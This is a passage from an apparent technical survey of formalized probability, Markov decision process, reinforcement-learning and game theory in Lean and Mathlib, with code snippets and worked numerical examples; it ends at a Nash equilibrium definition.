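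Mathlib has two types for probability distributions. A `PMF` gives each point a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It needs no σ-algebra, which makes it convenient for an agent's choice among finitely many actions. But because the weights have a finite sum, only countably many can be positive, so no `PMF` can describe an infinite sequence of fair coin flips. The more general type, `Measure`, can, but it requires a σ-algebra. Mathlib's `toMeasure` turns any `PMF` into a measure, but only a measure concentrated on countably many points can be turned into a `PMF`. Some Lean libraries for MDPs avoid `Measure` altogether.

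### Markov kernels

A Markov kernel describes one random step. Mathlib's definition, as Degenne (2025), in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, presents it, is roughly this:

```lean
structure Kernel (X Y : Type*) [MeasurableSpace X] [MeasurableSpace Y] where
  toFun : X → Measure Y
  measurable' : Measurable toFun
```

A kernel gives each point of `X` a measure on `Y`. The second field requires the measure of any fixed measurable set to vary measurably with the point, so that one can average over `X`. A separate condition, `IsMarkovKernel`, requires each measure to be a probability measure. Without it, the measures can have totals below 1, which allows the semimeasures discussed in the section on Kolmogorov complexity.

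In Degenne's weather example, the next day is good with probability 0.8 after a good day and 0.4 after a bad day. Composing this kernel with itself gives the probabilities for the weather two days ahead. Two days after a good day, the weather is good with probability `0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72`. The composition-product, written `⊗ₖ`, gives the joint probabilities for both days. After a good day, the sequence "good, then bad" has probability `0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16`.

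Policies and environments are kernels too. A policy takes the history and returns a distribution on actions. An environment takes the history and the action and returns a distribution on observations. Their composition-product takes a history and returns a joint distribution on the next action and observation.

### The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem

Applying such kernels in turn gives a distribution on histories of any finite length. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem extends these distributions to one on infinite histories. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) describes a Lean proof that is now part of Mathlib.

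Let `X₀, X₁, …` be spaces with σ-algebras, and for each `n` let `κₙ` be a Markov kernel that gives the distribution of entry `n + 1` from entries 0 to `n`. The theorem states that for each starting value there is exactly one probability measure on infinite sequences that agrees with the kernels at every finite length. The spaces can be of any kind. The proof works as follows:

1. A cylinder is a set of infinite sequences defined by a condition on finitely many entries. Its probability is that of the condition under the finite-length distribution.
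2. Carathéodory's extension theorem extends these probabilities to the whole σ-algebra if they pass one test. Whenever cylinders `A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …` have no sequence in common, their probabilities must tend to 0.
3. Suppose instead that every `Aₙ` has probability at least `ε > 0`. The probability of `Aₙ` is an average, over the first random entry, of the probability of `Aₙ` given that entry. These conditional probabilities decrease with `n`, and the average of their limits is still at least `ε`. So for some value `x₁`, all of them are at least `ε`.
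4. Repeating this gives `x₂`, `x₃` and so on. Each `Aₙ` depends on finitely many entries, so once those are fixed its conditional probability is 0 or 1. Since it is at least `ε`, it is 1, and the sequence belongs to `Aₙ`. The cylinders therefore have a sequence in common.

Marion had the most trouble with the composition of `κ₀` up to `κₙ₋₁`, which textbooks write with three dots. In Lean, `((x, y), z)` and `(x, (y, z))` have different types, so grouping the same compositions differently gives results that Lean cannot directly compare. Marion's kernel `partialTraj κ a b` avoids this by taking a whole history up to step `a` and returning a distribution on histories up to step `b`, with the existing steps copied. Running it from `a` to `b` and then from `b` to `c` gives the same kernel as running it from `a` to `c`, without any conversion. The limit as `b` grows is `traj κ a`, a kernel from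 histories up to step `a` to infinite histories.

For a policy and an environment, the construction takes a few lines:

```lean
import Mathlib
open MeasureTheory ProbabilityTheory Finset

variable {A O : Type} [MeasurableSpace A] [MeasurableSpace O]

noncomputable def interaction
    (policy : (n : ℕ) → Kernel (Iic n → A × O) A)
    (env : (n : ℕ) → Kernel ((Iic n → A × O) × A) O)
    [∀ n, IsMarkovKernel (policy n)] [∀ n, IsMarkovKernel (env n)] :
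    Kernel (Iic 0 → A × O) (ℕ → A × O) :=
  Kernel.traj (X := fun _ => A × O) (fun n => policy n ⊗ₖ env n) 0
```

`A` and `O` are the types of actions and observations. `Iic n` is the set of numbers from 0 to `n`, so `Iic n → A × O` is the type of histories up to step `n`. `interaction` takes the first action and observation and returns a measure on infinite histories. Adding a distribution over that first action and observation completes the model.

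As an example, suppose an agent pulls one of two levers at each step and observes a win or a loss. It starts with either lever with probability 0.5. After that, it repeats its last choice with probability 0.9 if it won and 0.3 if it lost. The left lever usually wins with probability 0.6 and the right with 0.2, but a lever that has just won has half its usual chance. The probability of winning on the left and then losing on the left is:

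| Step | Policy | Environment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: left, win | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1: left, loss | 0.9 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.189 |

The measure from the theorem gives probability 0.189 to the set of all infinite histories that begin this way. Changing the policy changes only the factor 0.45, so the same environment kernel can be used to compare any number of policies.

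Mathlib also has a theorem that the conditional expectation of a quantity under `traj`, given the history up to step `b`, is almost everywhere equal to its average under `traj κ b` started from that history. In the example, the probability of a loss at step 1 after a win on the left is `0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.71`. Papers define an agent's expected future reward by averaging forward like this, while convergence theorems use conditional expectations. Marion's theorem connects the two.

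If every kernel ignores the past, the entries are independent. Marion used this case to construct products of any family of probability measures, including the infinite sequence of coin flips that a probabilistic program needs. Johannes Hölzl had already proved the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem in Isabelle, but with the same space at every step. Marion's version allows different spaces, so steps could alternate between actions and observations.

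### Kolmogorov's extension theorem

Kolmogorov's extension theorem constructs the same kind of measure from a distribution for every finite set of times, instead of from kernels. These distributions must be consistent, meaning that ignoring some of the times in a set gives the distribution for the remaining times. The full set of times can be uncountable, as in a continuous-time process.

In exchange, the theorem needs a condition on the spaces. Without kernels, the proof cannot choose a common sequence one entry at a time, as steps 3 and 4 above do, so it uses compact sets, which must approximate every measurable set from inside. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each space is complete and second-countable under a distance function that may be infinite and may be 0 between different points. The real numbers and every countable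 set with its usual discrete distance satisfy this assumption.

For agents with countably many actions and observations, both theorems apply, and the better choice depends on how a paper defines an environment. If the definition gives the probability of each finite sequence of observations for given actions, turning it into a kernel requires dividing by the probability of the history so far. When that probability is 0, the formalizer must choose the kernel's value arbitrarily. Kolmogorov's theorem doesn't require this division, but it gives a separate measure for each fixed sequence of actions, so adding a policy takes more work.

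Carathéodory's theorem and the definition of a consistent family are in Mathlib, and Marion's proof uses both. Kolmogorov's theorem is in the Brownian-motion project, whose members were still moving their code into Mathlib in December 2025.

### Conditional distributions and posteriors

The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem builds a joint distribution from conditional ones. A learning agent also has to do the reverse and derive the distribution of hypotheses given the data from the joint distribution of both. Mathlib has had conditional expectations for some time, but each one concerns a single quantity. The disintegration theorem, which Degenne formalized, provides the conditional distributions together as a kernel.

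In its simplest form, the theorem splits a finite measure on pairs `(y, z)` into a measure on `y` and a kernel from `y` to `z`. The space of `z` must be standard Borel, meaning that its measurable sets are generated by the open sets of some complete metric space with a countable dense subset. Degenne notes that most spaces in applied mathematics are standard Borel, and so is the space of infinite histories with countably many actions and observations.

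Mathlib uses the theorem to define `condDistrib`, the conditional distribution of one random variable given another, and `posterior`, which reverses a kernel. If an agent gives good and bad weather today equal prior probability and then learns that tomorrow's weather will be good, the kernel above gives a posterior probability of `0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4)`, or 2/3, that today's weather is good. Degenne also proved Bayes' theorem for `posterior`. The general version assumes that the data's distribution under each hypothesis has a density relative to the data's overall distribution. This always holds when there are countably many hypotheses, so an agent whose hypotheses are programs needs no extra assumption.

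A posterior is unique only up to data of probability 0, which is a problem for an agent that considers actions it will never take. If its policy never pulls a particular lever, conditioning the joint distribution on a pull of that lever can give any answer, and Lean will accept a proof that uses whichever answer the construction returns. An environment kernel avoids this because it specifies a response to every action after every history. Formalizers should therefore start from the environment kernel rather than recover it by conditioning.

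The proof of the bound on Solomonoff's prediction errors, discussed in the section on Kolmogorov complexity, uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. In October 2025, Degenne reported that Mathlib had the definition of this divergence but only a few of its properties. Other properties were in a separate repository.

### Martingales, stopping and averages

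A martingale is a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value, given the history so far, equals the current value. The standard example for a learning agent is a likelihood ratio. Suppose the true source is a fair coin, and a rival hypothesis assigns heads probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is the rival's probability of the data divided by the true probability, so it is multiplied by 1.6 after each head and by 0.4 after each tail. These factors average 1 under the fair coin, so the ratio is a martingale. If the rival is a semimeasure, the ratio can decrease on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

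By Doob's convergence theorem, a martingale converges with probability 1 if its expected absolute value stays bounded. A likelihood ratio is never negative and has expected value 1, so the theorem applies. In the example, the ratio converges to 0, so the agent eventually rejects the rival. Kexing Ying and Degenne added the theorem to Mathlib, in a form that also covers supermartingales after a change of sign.

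Degenne's proof of disintegration uses this theorem. To find the probability that `z` lies in a set `C` given `y`, one divides the space of `y` into finitely many cells and computes, for each cell, the probability that `z` is in `C` given that `y` is in that cell. As the cells get finer, the probabilities for the cells containing `y` form a martingale whose limit is the conditional probability at `y`.

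Mathlib has also had the discrete-time optional stopping theorem since 2022. A stopping time is a rule for when to stop that uses only the history so far. If the rule always stops within a fixed number of steps, the martingale's expected value when it stops equals its starting value, so a gambler in a fair game gains nothing on average by choosing when to quit. Doob's maximal inequality, also in Mathlib, implies that the likelihood ratio described above has at most a 1/20 probability of reaching 20 within any fixed number of steps.

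The strong law of large numbers has been in Mathlib since 2022. It states that the average of pairwise independent random variables with the same distribution converges to their expected value as their number grows. An agent's rewards seldom meet these conditions, because its actions depend on earlier observations. The usual remedy is to subtract each reward's conditional expectation from it, which leaves the steps of a martingale.

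Mathlib has Hoeffding's inequality, which gives bounds after a finite number of steps. For example, the total of 100 independent rewards between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by 10 or more with probability at most `e^(−2)`, about 14%. Degenne also defined a conditional version of the inequality's main assumption, which is needed for theorems about agents that learn from their own choices.

### Markov chains and ergodic theorems

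In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one, and the same kernel applies at every step. `traj` gives the measure on the chain's infinite histories. The weather chain has a stationary distribution in which two thirds of days are good, and approaches it from any start. Mathlib defines what it means for a kernel to leave a measure unchanged, but it seems to have little on when a chain converges to such a measure.

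By 2023 Mathlib defined ergodic maps and had von Neumann's ergodic theorem, in which time averages converge in mean square, but it did not yet have Birkhoff's, in which they converge for almost every history. A formalizer who needs Birkhoff's theorem, perhaps for an agent that maximizes its average reward, would need to check whether the current version has it.

### Brownian motion and stochastic integration

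Most agent theory uses discrete steps, but some control problems run in continuous time, where the basic source of randomness is Brownian motion. This is a random continuous path whose changes over separate periods are independent and normally distributed. Degenne and colleagues constructed it in Lean by specifying its distribution at every finite set of times, applying Kolmogorov's theorem to get a process, and proving that a version of this process has continuous paths. *Formalization of Brownian motion*, the project's tour of its code, includes a proof that any process with independent increments and the same distribution as Brownian motion at each time also has the same law, which is good evidence that the definition is right.

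The project's members also added definitions and lemmas about random variables to Mathlib, which benefited discrete probability. As of December 2025, they had not yet proved that Brownian motion is a martingale or that it starts afresh at random stopping times.

Their next goal was stochastic integration, which sums small random changes weighted by a strategy that can react to them. According to *Stochastic integrals in Lean* (2026), a set of project slides from January, they had defined the integral for strategies that change finitely often. Extending it to a general martingale requires the Doob–Meyer decomposition, which they had barely begun. The slides list optional stopping in continuous time as finished for martingales but not for submartingales, which tend to rise.

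For Brownian motion, the process that the decomposition would supply is elapsed time, so the decomposition isn't needed. In *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion*, Coelho (2026) uses this fact to construct the Itô integral and prove a restricted form of Itô's formula, the chain rule for such integrals, in about 7,900 lines. Coelho knows of no earlier formal proof in any system. By November the library had grown to about 158,000 lines and included stochastic differential equations (Coelho, 2026, *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4*).

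He is an independent researcher, and the library has not been through Mathlib's review. In his own audit, he found a convergence theorem that was vacuous because its hypothesis could never be true. He also mentions StochBench, a benchmark that shows how people work around missing definitions. Because notions such as the Itô integral are missing, 336 of its 450 problems state the required properties as assumptions.

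The table grades Mathlib's coverage by topic, from information between October 2025 and November 2026 except for the chain and ergodic results discussed above.

| Topic | Mathlib | Separate packages |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels and measures on infinite histories | Main theorems proved | |
| Conditional distributions and posteriors | Main theorems proved | |
| Discrete-time martingales | Main theorems proved | |
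| Kullback-Leibler divergence | Definition with basic lemmas | Further properties |
| Long-run behaviour of Markov chains | Apparently little beyond definitions | |
| Brownian motion | Definition of its distribution, without continuous paths | Construction and many properties |
| Itô integral | Apparently no definition | Constructed for Brownian motion |

### Measurability, infinite values and exceptions of probability zero

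Papers about agents seldom mention measurability, but in Lean every kernel comes with a proof of it, and so do most random variables. If there are countably many actions and observations, there are countably many finite histories, so one can treat every set of histories as measurable, which makes every policy measurable. With real-valued observations, one has to prove that even choosing the best action is measurable. Degenne and colleagues reduced this work with `HasLaw`, a single statement that a random variable is measurable and has a given distribution. Without it, finding the expected value of a function of that variable requires rewriting the integral and supplying the measurability proof each time.

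Omitting a condition can also change what a statement means. Some of Mathlib's operations on kernels only make sense for kernels that are countable sums of finite ones. They return 0 for any other kernel, so that users don't have to repeat the condition in every formula. Lean therefore accepts a statement without the condition, but the statement may then be about the zero kernel.

If one starts `traj` from a given history, the resulting infinite history should begin with that history with probability 1. This cannot be proved in Lean for arbitrary spaces, because the set of histories that begin differently may not be measurable. Marion had to prove an equation between two joint distributions and use that instead. The problem does not arise if single points are measurable, as they are for countable sets of actions and observations.

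Mathlib's measures take values in the non-negative reals with infinity added, where subtraction stops at zero, as in `ENat`. Mathlib has two integrals. The Lebesgue integral, `lintegral`, handles non-negative functions and may be infinite. The Bochner integral, `integral`, handles real- or vector-valued functions and returns 0 if the function is not integrable. An agent that can gain or lose reward needs the Bochner integral. Bounded, discounted rewards have a finite total, so integrability is easy to prove. But if a definition sums undiscounted rewards, an agent with infinite expected reward could formally have value 0.

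Textbook definitions may need translating as well. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), which formalizes a probability textbook, proves that the book's step-by-step definition of the integral agrees with `lintegral`, so it can use Mathlib's convergence theorems without proving them again.

Many equations in probability hold only almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of probability 0. For example, two versions of a conditional expectation can differ on such a set. A proof can safely combine countably many of these equations, because the union of countably many sets of probability 0 also has probability 0. This can fail for uncountably many sets. If `U` is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, each particular `t` differs from `U` with probability 1, but the probability that every `t` differs from `U` is 0.

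Mathlib's `condExpKernel`, which requires a standard Borel space, avoids much of this by choosing all the conditional probabilities together, so that they form a measure for each history. But the order of quantifiers still matters in theorems about agents, because there are usually uncountably many policies. "For every policy, the agent's estimate of its value converges with probability 1" is weaker than "with probability 1, the estimates converge for every policy". A paper can be ambiguous between the two, but a formalizer has to choose one.

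## Markov decision processes

The policies and environments in the previous section could depend on the whole history. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a simpler model, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. MDPs are the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Two of the six results in the first section's table are about MDPs.

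### Values and the Bellman operator

A finite MDP has finitely many states and actions, a probability for each transition, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor `γ` that is at least 0 and below 1. One way to write this in Lean is:

```lean
import Mathlib

structure FiniteMDP (S A : Type) [Fintype S] where
  p : S → A → S → ℝ
  r : S → A → ℝ
  γ : ℝ
  p_nonneg : ∀ s a t, 0 ≤ p s a t
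  p_sum : ∀ s a, ∑ t, p s a t = 1
  γ_nonneg : 0 ≤ γ
  γ_lt_one : γ < 1

noncomputable def bellman {S A : Type} [Fintype S] [Fintype A] [Nonempty A]
    (M : FiniteMDP S A) (v : S → ℝ) (s : S) : ℝ :=
  Finset.univ.sup' Finset.univ_nonempty
    fun a => M.r s a + M.γ * ∑ t, M.p s a t * v t
```

Here `p s a t` is the probability of moving to state `t` after action `a` in state `s`, and `r s a` is the reward for that action.

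A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind, a stationary deterministic policy, always takes the same action in the same state. A policy's discounted value from a state is the expected value of `r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …`, where `rₜ` is the reward at step `t`. If there is only one state and one action, with reward 1 and discount `γ = 0.9`, the value is `1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10`.

The Bellman operator, `bellman` in the code, takes an estimate `v` of every state's value and returns a new one. For each action, it adds the immediate reward to the discounted average of `v` over the next states, then keeps the largest result. In the one-state example it sends `v` to `1 + 0.9v`. Applying the operator repeatedly is called value iteration, and starting from 0 it gives 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on. The error starts at 10 and shrinks by 10% each round, to about 0.05 after 50 rounds.

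The error shrinks like this in every finite MDP. Suppose two estimates differ by at most `d` in every state. For any action, their averages over the next states also differ by at most `d`, and discounting reduces this to `γd`. Adding the immediate reward doesn't change the difference, because the reward is the same for both estimates, and taking the maximum over actions cannot increase it. The operator is therefore a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest difference between any two estimates by at most `γ`. Mathlib contains Banach's fixed-point theorem, which implies that the operator has exactly one fixed point `v*` and that value iteration converges to `v*` from any starting estimate.

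The fixed point also yields an optimal policy. Let `π` choose, in each state, an action that gives the largest result for `v*`. The operator that always uses `π`'s actions then leaves `v*` unchanged, so `v*` is the value of `π`. The operator for any other stationary policy maps `v*` to a function that is no larger in any state. When this operator is applied repeatedly, the results stay at or below `v*` and converge to that policy's value, so no stationary policy does better than `π`.

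### What formalized MDP theory covers

"Formalized MDP theory" can refer to three subjects. Dynamic programming computes optimal values from known probabilities and rewards, as value iteration does. Learning theory studies whether estimates converge when an algorithm only observes sampled transitions. Structural results describe the optimal policies, such as the result that one stationary policy is optimal from every state. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, argues that most earlier formal work belongs to dynamic programming, because the algorithms it covers involve no randomness.

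Mathlib appears to have no definition of an MDP, so its coverage of MDPs gets the lowest of the first section's four grades. It does have Markov kernels and Banach's theorem, and Mathlib's *Row- and Column-stochastic matrices* defines square matrices with non-negative entries whose rows each sum to 1. Such a matrix gives the probabilities of moving between states under a fixed stationary policy. Each Lean package discussed below supplies its own definition of an MDP.

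### Dynamic programming in three proof assistants

Isabelle has the most complete theory. Hölzl's *Markov Decision Processes* represents an agent's situation as a configuration containing the current state, the agent's choice of a distribution over next states, and a new configuration for each possible next state. The agent can behave differently when it returns to the same state, so the theory covers policies with memory. A later Isabelle development added rewards and proved that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal for discounted reward. It also supports verified versions of value iteration and of policy iteration, which alternates between computing the current policy's value and switching to the actions that are best according to that value.

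In value iteration, if one more application of the operator changes an estimate by at most `c`, the estimate is within `c/(1 − γ)` of the optimum. In the one-state example, the estimate 2.71 changes by 0.729, so its error is at most 7.29. Verified programs tend to be slow, so fast, unverified code can do all the iterations except the last, and verified code can do the last one and bound the error. In tests in Isabelle, this gave a significant speed-up.

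Twenty on/off variables give over a million states, so larger problems need a more compact description. This is possible when each variable depends on only a few others, and MDPs with this structure are called factored. In *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz verified an algorithm for factored MDPs in Isabelle, which they had to modify during the formalization. They also built a verified checker for solutions to linear programs, and derived a program that runs well enough on benchmark problems to be practical.

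In Coq, *CertRL* (2020) proves that value and policy iteration converge for finite MDPs. Its transition function returns a distribution, and composing the function with itself gives the distribution after any number of steps, so the proofs need no matrices. The value of a policy is a discounted sum of the expected rewards at each step. Each expected reward concerns only finitely many steps, so the definition doesn't need probabilities on infinite histories. *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (2022) uses the same definitions, with each state having its own non-empty finite set of actions and all rewards sharing a common bound.

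Lean has less MDP theory. *TorchLean* (2026), a library for neural networks, includes a small amount. Its *Finite Stochastic MDP Proofs* show that the Bellman operator is a contraction, that it has at most one fixed point, and that the distance to a fixed point shrinks by the factor `γ` each time the operator is applied. They do not yet show that a fixed point exists. Banach's theorem would prove this, but TorchLean defines its own distance between value functions, so someone must first connect that distance to Mathlib's metric spaces. The greedy-policy argument above would then take little more work, because TorchLean already has most of the other lemmas it uses.

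TorchLean's *Measure-Theoretic Discounted MDPs (Markov Kernels)* extends the definition to arbitrary measurable spaces of states and actions. The transition becomes one of Mathlib's kernels, but the optimality operator still requires finitely many actions. TorchLean's *Markov-Kernel MDP Proofs (Measure Theory)* again proves contraction and uniqueness, for bounded measurable value functions. Existence would need an extra assumption, because TorchLean's conditions on an MDP don't bound the rewards. For example, if the states are the real numbers and the reward equals the state, no bounded function satisfies the Bellman equation.

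### Learning from a single run

Q-learning estimates the value `q(s, a)` of taking each action in each state and behaving optimally afterwards. It doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. After taking action `a` in state `s`, receiving reward `r` and arriving in state `s'`, it makes this change:

```
q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max_b q(s', b) − q(s, a))
```

If the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 5, and the discount is 0.9, the target is 5.5. With a step size `α` of 0.1, the new estimate is 4.15.

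Temporal-difference (TD) learning makes similar changes to estimate the value of a fixed policy. In the linear version, the estimated value of a state is a weighted sum of the state's features, and the algorithm learns the weights.

Zhang proved in Lean that both algorithms converge with probability 1 when the samples are Markovian, meaning that they come from successive steps of one run and so depend on each other. He describes this as the first formal proof of either result. For Q-learning, he assumes the following:

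- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent follows a fixed policy while it learns.
- Every state-action pair can be reached from every other, and the process has no forced cycle.
- The step size at time `t` is `1/(t + 2)^ν`, with `ν` strictly between 2/3 and 1.

The estimates then converge to the optimal values, even if the agent's behaviour is far from optimal. The linear TD result requires the corresponding assumptions about the states, and also that no feature be a linear combination of the others. Its update uses the expected reward in each state instead of a sampled one. The weights converge to a particular limit, which need not give the true values if the features cannot express them.

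The proof has four main steps:

1. Zhang writes each update as a move in the average direction plus noise.
2. He finds a measure of the error that the average move reduces. For linear TD, the squared distance to the limit is enough. For Q-learning, the natural measure is the largest error in any entry, but the proof needs a smooth function. He therefore uses the sum of the `p`-th powers of the errors, raised to the power `2/p`, with a large enough `p`. With 40 state-action pairs and a contraction factor of 0.99, `p` has to exceed 367.
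3. The Robbins–Siegmund theorem then shows that the error tends to 0. Zhang's version applies to a non-negative quantity whose expected next value, given the history, is at most `(1 − Tₙ)` times its current value plus a constant times `Tₙ²`. The numbers `Tₙ` must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. This is enough if the samples are independent.
4. For Markovian samples, he groups the steps into blocks and looks only at the estimate at the start of each block. The average over a block is close to the long-run average, and the remaining error is small enough for the theorem in step 3 to apply. Further inequalities control the estimates within each block.

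Textbook proofs usually compare the updates with a differential equation instead. Zhang chose the block argument because Mathlib had very few results on differential equations and control theory. This choice restricts the theorem, since the block argument needs `ν > 2/3`. A paper proof already covers `ν = 1`, and Zhang expects it to be straightforward to formalize. To cover `1/2 < ν ≤ 2/3`, he would need to either extend the block argument or formalize the differential-equation approach.

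Proofs connecting existing theories also took a lot of work. Zhang needed about 1,000 lines of Lean, roughly a tenth of the project, to prove that the expected value of a function several steps ahead, given the history, is a weighted sum over the possible states. This is obvious on paper, but Mathlib defines conditional expectation abstractly. It also constructs the measure on infinite histories for kernels that may depend on the whole past, so he had to simplify the construction for Markov chains.

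Earlier work in other proof assistants had come close to proving that Q-learning converges. Vajjha and colleagues in Coq and Mark Chevallier in Isabelle formalized Dvoretzky's theorem, another convergence theorem for noisy updates. According to Zhang, the theorem easily implies convergence for a version of Q-learning in which each state-action pair's step size depends on how often the agent has visited that pair. If all pairs share one step size, a proof must also show that the step sizes applied to each pair sum to infinity with probability 1. Chevallier's development lacked the measure on infinite histories needed to state this.

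Zhang's package also fills part of the gap in Mathlib's theory of Markov chains. It proves that a finite aperiodic chain in which every state can reach every other has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it at a geometric rate. In the previous section's weather chain, tomorrow is good with probability at least 0.4 and bad with probability at least 0.2, whatever today's weather is. Any two forecasts therefore share at least 0.6 of their probability after one day, so the difference between them shrinks to at most 0.4 of what it was. Banach's theorem then gives the stationary distribution, just as it gives the fixed point of the Bellman operator.

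The package in Zhang's *RL Theory in Lean* mirrors Mathlib's file structure so that parts of it could move there easily. In early December 2026, the package's description listed no part that Mathlib had accepted. Some of its definitions, such as that of a row-stochastic matrix, now overlap with Mathlib's and would need to be reconciled before they could move.

He had not used Lean before and finished the project in three months of part-time work, with help from Gemini and ChatGPT. In November 2025 he judged that language models were mostly good at proving statements someone had already formalized. He did not think they could reliably translate theorems into Lean or design an extensible framework. This is one user's assessment of older models, but it matches the difference between proofs and definitions described in earlier sections.

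### MDPLib's finite distributions

According to *Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean*, the developers of the package MDPLib want verified algorithms for MDPs of moderate size, including robust and risk-averse ones, and proofs that others can use separately. They chose not to use Mathlib's measure theory because Lean can't execute it, its probabilities must be real numbers, and it has no quantiles.

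In MDPLib, a distribution is a list of non-negative weights on a finite set that sum to 1. The weights can come from any ordered field. Lean can compute every definition exactly when the weights are rational, and real weights give the standard theory. There are no measurability conditions to prove. MDPLib still uses Mathlib's theory of convex combinations and proves that its own expectations agree with that theory.

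MDPLib includes a function that computes value at risk, a measure of how bad an outcome may be, and a proof that the function is correct. At risk level `α`, the value at risk is the number `v` for which the probability of a result below `v` is at most `α` and the probability of a result of at most `v` is greater than `α`. If a policy earns 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise, its value at risk is 0 at level 0.05 and 10 at level 0.2.

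The part on MDPs is much less developed. In mid-November 2026, it defined a finite MDP and finite histories, but its contents listed no Bellman operator or value iteration. Several proofs were incomplete, including the proof that there are `S·(S·A)^t` histories of length `t` for `S` states and `A` actions. The file on conditional value at risk, which averages over the worst outcomes, contained only notes. By the first section's grades, MDPLib has a definition of an MDP and some basic lemmas about histories.

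Finite distributions are enough for much of dynamic programming. If the probabilities, rewards and discount are rational, the optimal values are rational too, because a fixed policy's values solve a system of linear equations with rational coefficients. Banach's fixed-point theorem does not apply over the rationals, since a sequence of rationals can converge to an irrational number. A proof would have to use linear algebra or work over the real numbers.

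The approach excludes state spaces such as the positions of a robot on a line, as well as distributions on infinite histories. Zhang's theorem can't be stated with MDPLib's distributions, because its "with probability 1" refers to infinitely long runs. Applying the theorem to an MDPLib model requires translating the model's weights into Zhang's matrices, which should be a small task if the weights are real numbers.

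### Harder cases

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives observations but does not see the state. Suppose a machine is either working or broken, with equal probability, and a test gives the right answer 80% of the time. After one test indicates a fault, the agent should assign probability 0.8 to the machine being broken. If a second, independent test also indicates a fault, the probability rises to `0.64/(0.64 + 0.04)`, or about 0.94. These beliefs contain everything in the history that matters for future decisions, so a POMDP is equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs.

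None of these Lean packages defines a POMDP, and there seems to be no definition elsewhere in Lean. Even with two hidden states, a belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so MDPLib's finite state spaces cannot represent the MDP on beliefs in general. TorchLean's general definition could represent it, and Mathlib's `posterior` could supply the belief update. The formalizer would still have to prove that beliefs change according to a Markov kernel and that every policy has the same value in the POMDP and the MDP on beliefs.

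Lean has a definition of history-dependent policies. In *Defining an Algorithm*, an algorithm consists of a distribution for the first action and policy kernels like those in the previous section. An environment consists of a distribution for the first observation, here called feedback, and the matching kernels for later feedback. The environment is an MDP if the feedback consists of a reward and the next state, and depends only on the latest state and action.

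These definitions belong to a package on bandits, problems where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In *Bandit algorithms in Lean*, Degenne and Rauber bound the regret of two algorithms, meaning how much less they earn on average than they would by always choosing the best option. One algorithm tries every option equally often and then commits to the one that did best. The other always picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its average reward.

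Connecting this package to dynamic programming would require proving that memory does not help in a discounted MDP. Whatever the history, the expected reward of the next action plus the discounted expected value of `v*` in the next state is at most `v*` in the current state. Over `n` steps, the expected discounted rewards plus `γⁿ` times the expected final `v*` are therefore at most the initial `v*`. If rewards are bounded, the `γⁿ` term tends to zero as `n` grows. Marion's proof that an average under `traj` equals a conditional expectation would help with formalizing this argument in Lean.

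Average reward requires a different theory, because without discounting the Bellman operator is no longer a contraction. In the one-state example, the iterates become 1, 2, 3 and so on, although the average reward is 1. For a fixed policy on a suitable finite chain, the average is a weighted sum of the rewards under the stationary distribution, which Zhang's package provides. For example, if a good day earns 3 and a bad day 0, the average reward in the weather chain is 2 a day. Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang's and TorchLean's MDP theorems cover discounted reward, and MDPLib lists no average-reward criterion, though another Lean package may have one. A formal treatment would be useful, since Zhang cites a peer-reviewed paper on learning with average reward whose main proof later turned out to be invalid.

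Theorems about power-seeking state that, for most reward functions, optimal policies keep options open. Suppose an agent can go left and end in state A, or go right and then choose between B and C. It reaches any of these states in two moves and stays there forever, and only these three states give rewards. If the three rewards are distinct, going right is optimal for four of the six ways to assign them to the states. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns every assignment that makes left optimal into one that makes right optimal, so right is optimal for at least as many assignments as left.

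TorchLean and MDPLib both store a single reward function inside each MDP. A theorem about "most" reward functions can still quantify over rewards by replacing that function, without a new definition of an MDP. The theorem also needs an exact definition of "most", and neither package lists one. If "most" refers to a count over permutations, Mathlib's finite sets and permutations supply the basic tools. If it refers to a probability distribution on reward functions, one also has to show that the set of rewards for which an action is optimal is measurable. In a finite MDP, the contraction property implies that changing every reward by at most `ε` changes the optimal values by at most `ε/(1 − γ)`. The optimal values are therefore continuous in the rewards, so the set is closed and hence measurable.

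## Games and equilibrium

The learning agents in the previous section act in an environment with fixed probabilities. If the environment contains other agents, each agent's best action depends on what the others do. Game theory studies these situations. Its central theorem, on the existence of equilibria, has several proofs in Lean, all outside Mathlib.

### Games, mixed strategies and equilibrium

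A game in normal form consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Such a combination is a strategy profile. In Lean:

```lean
import Mathlib

structure Game (N : Type) where
  S : N → Type
  u : ((i : N) → S i) → N → ℝ

def Game.IsNash {N : Type} [DecidableEq N] (G : Game N)
    (σ : (i : N) → G.S i) : Prop :=
  ∀ (i : N) (s : G.S i), G.u (Function.update σ i s) i ≤ G.u σ i
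```

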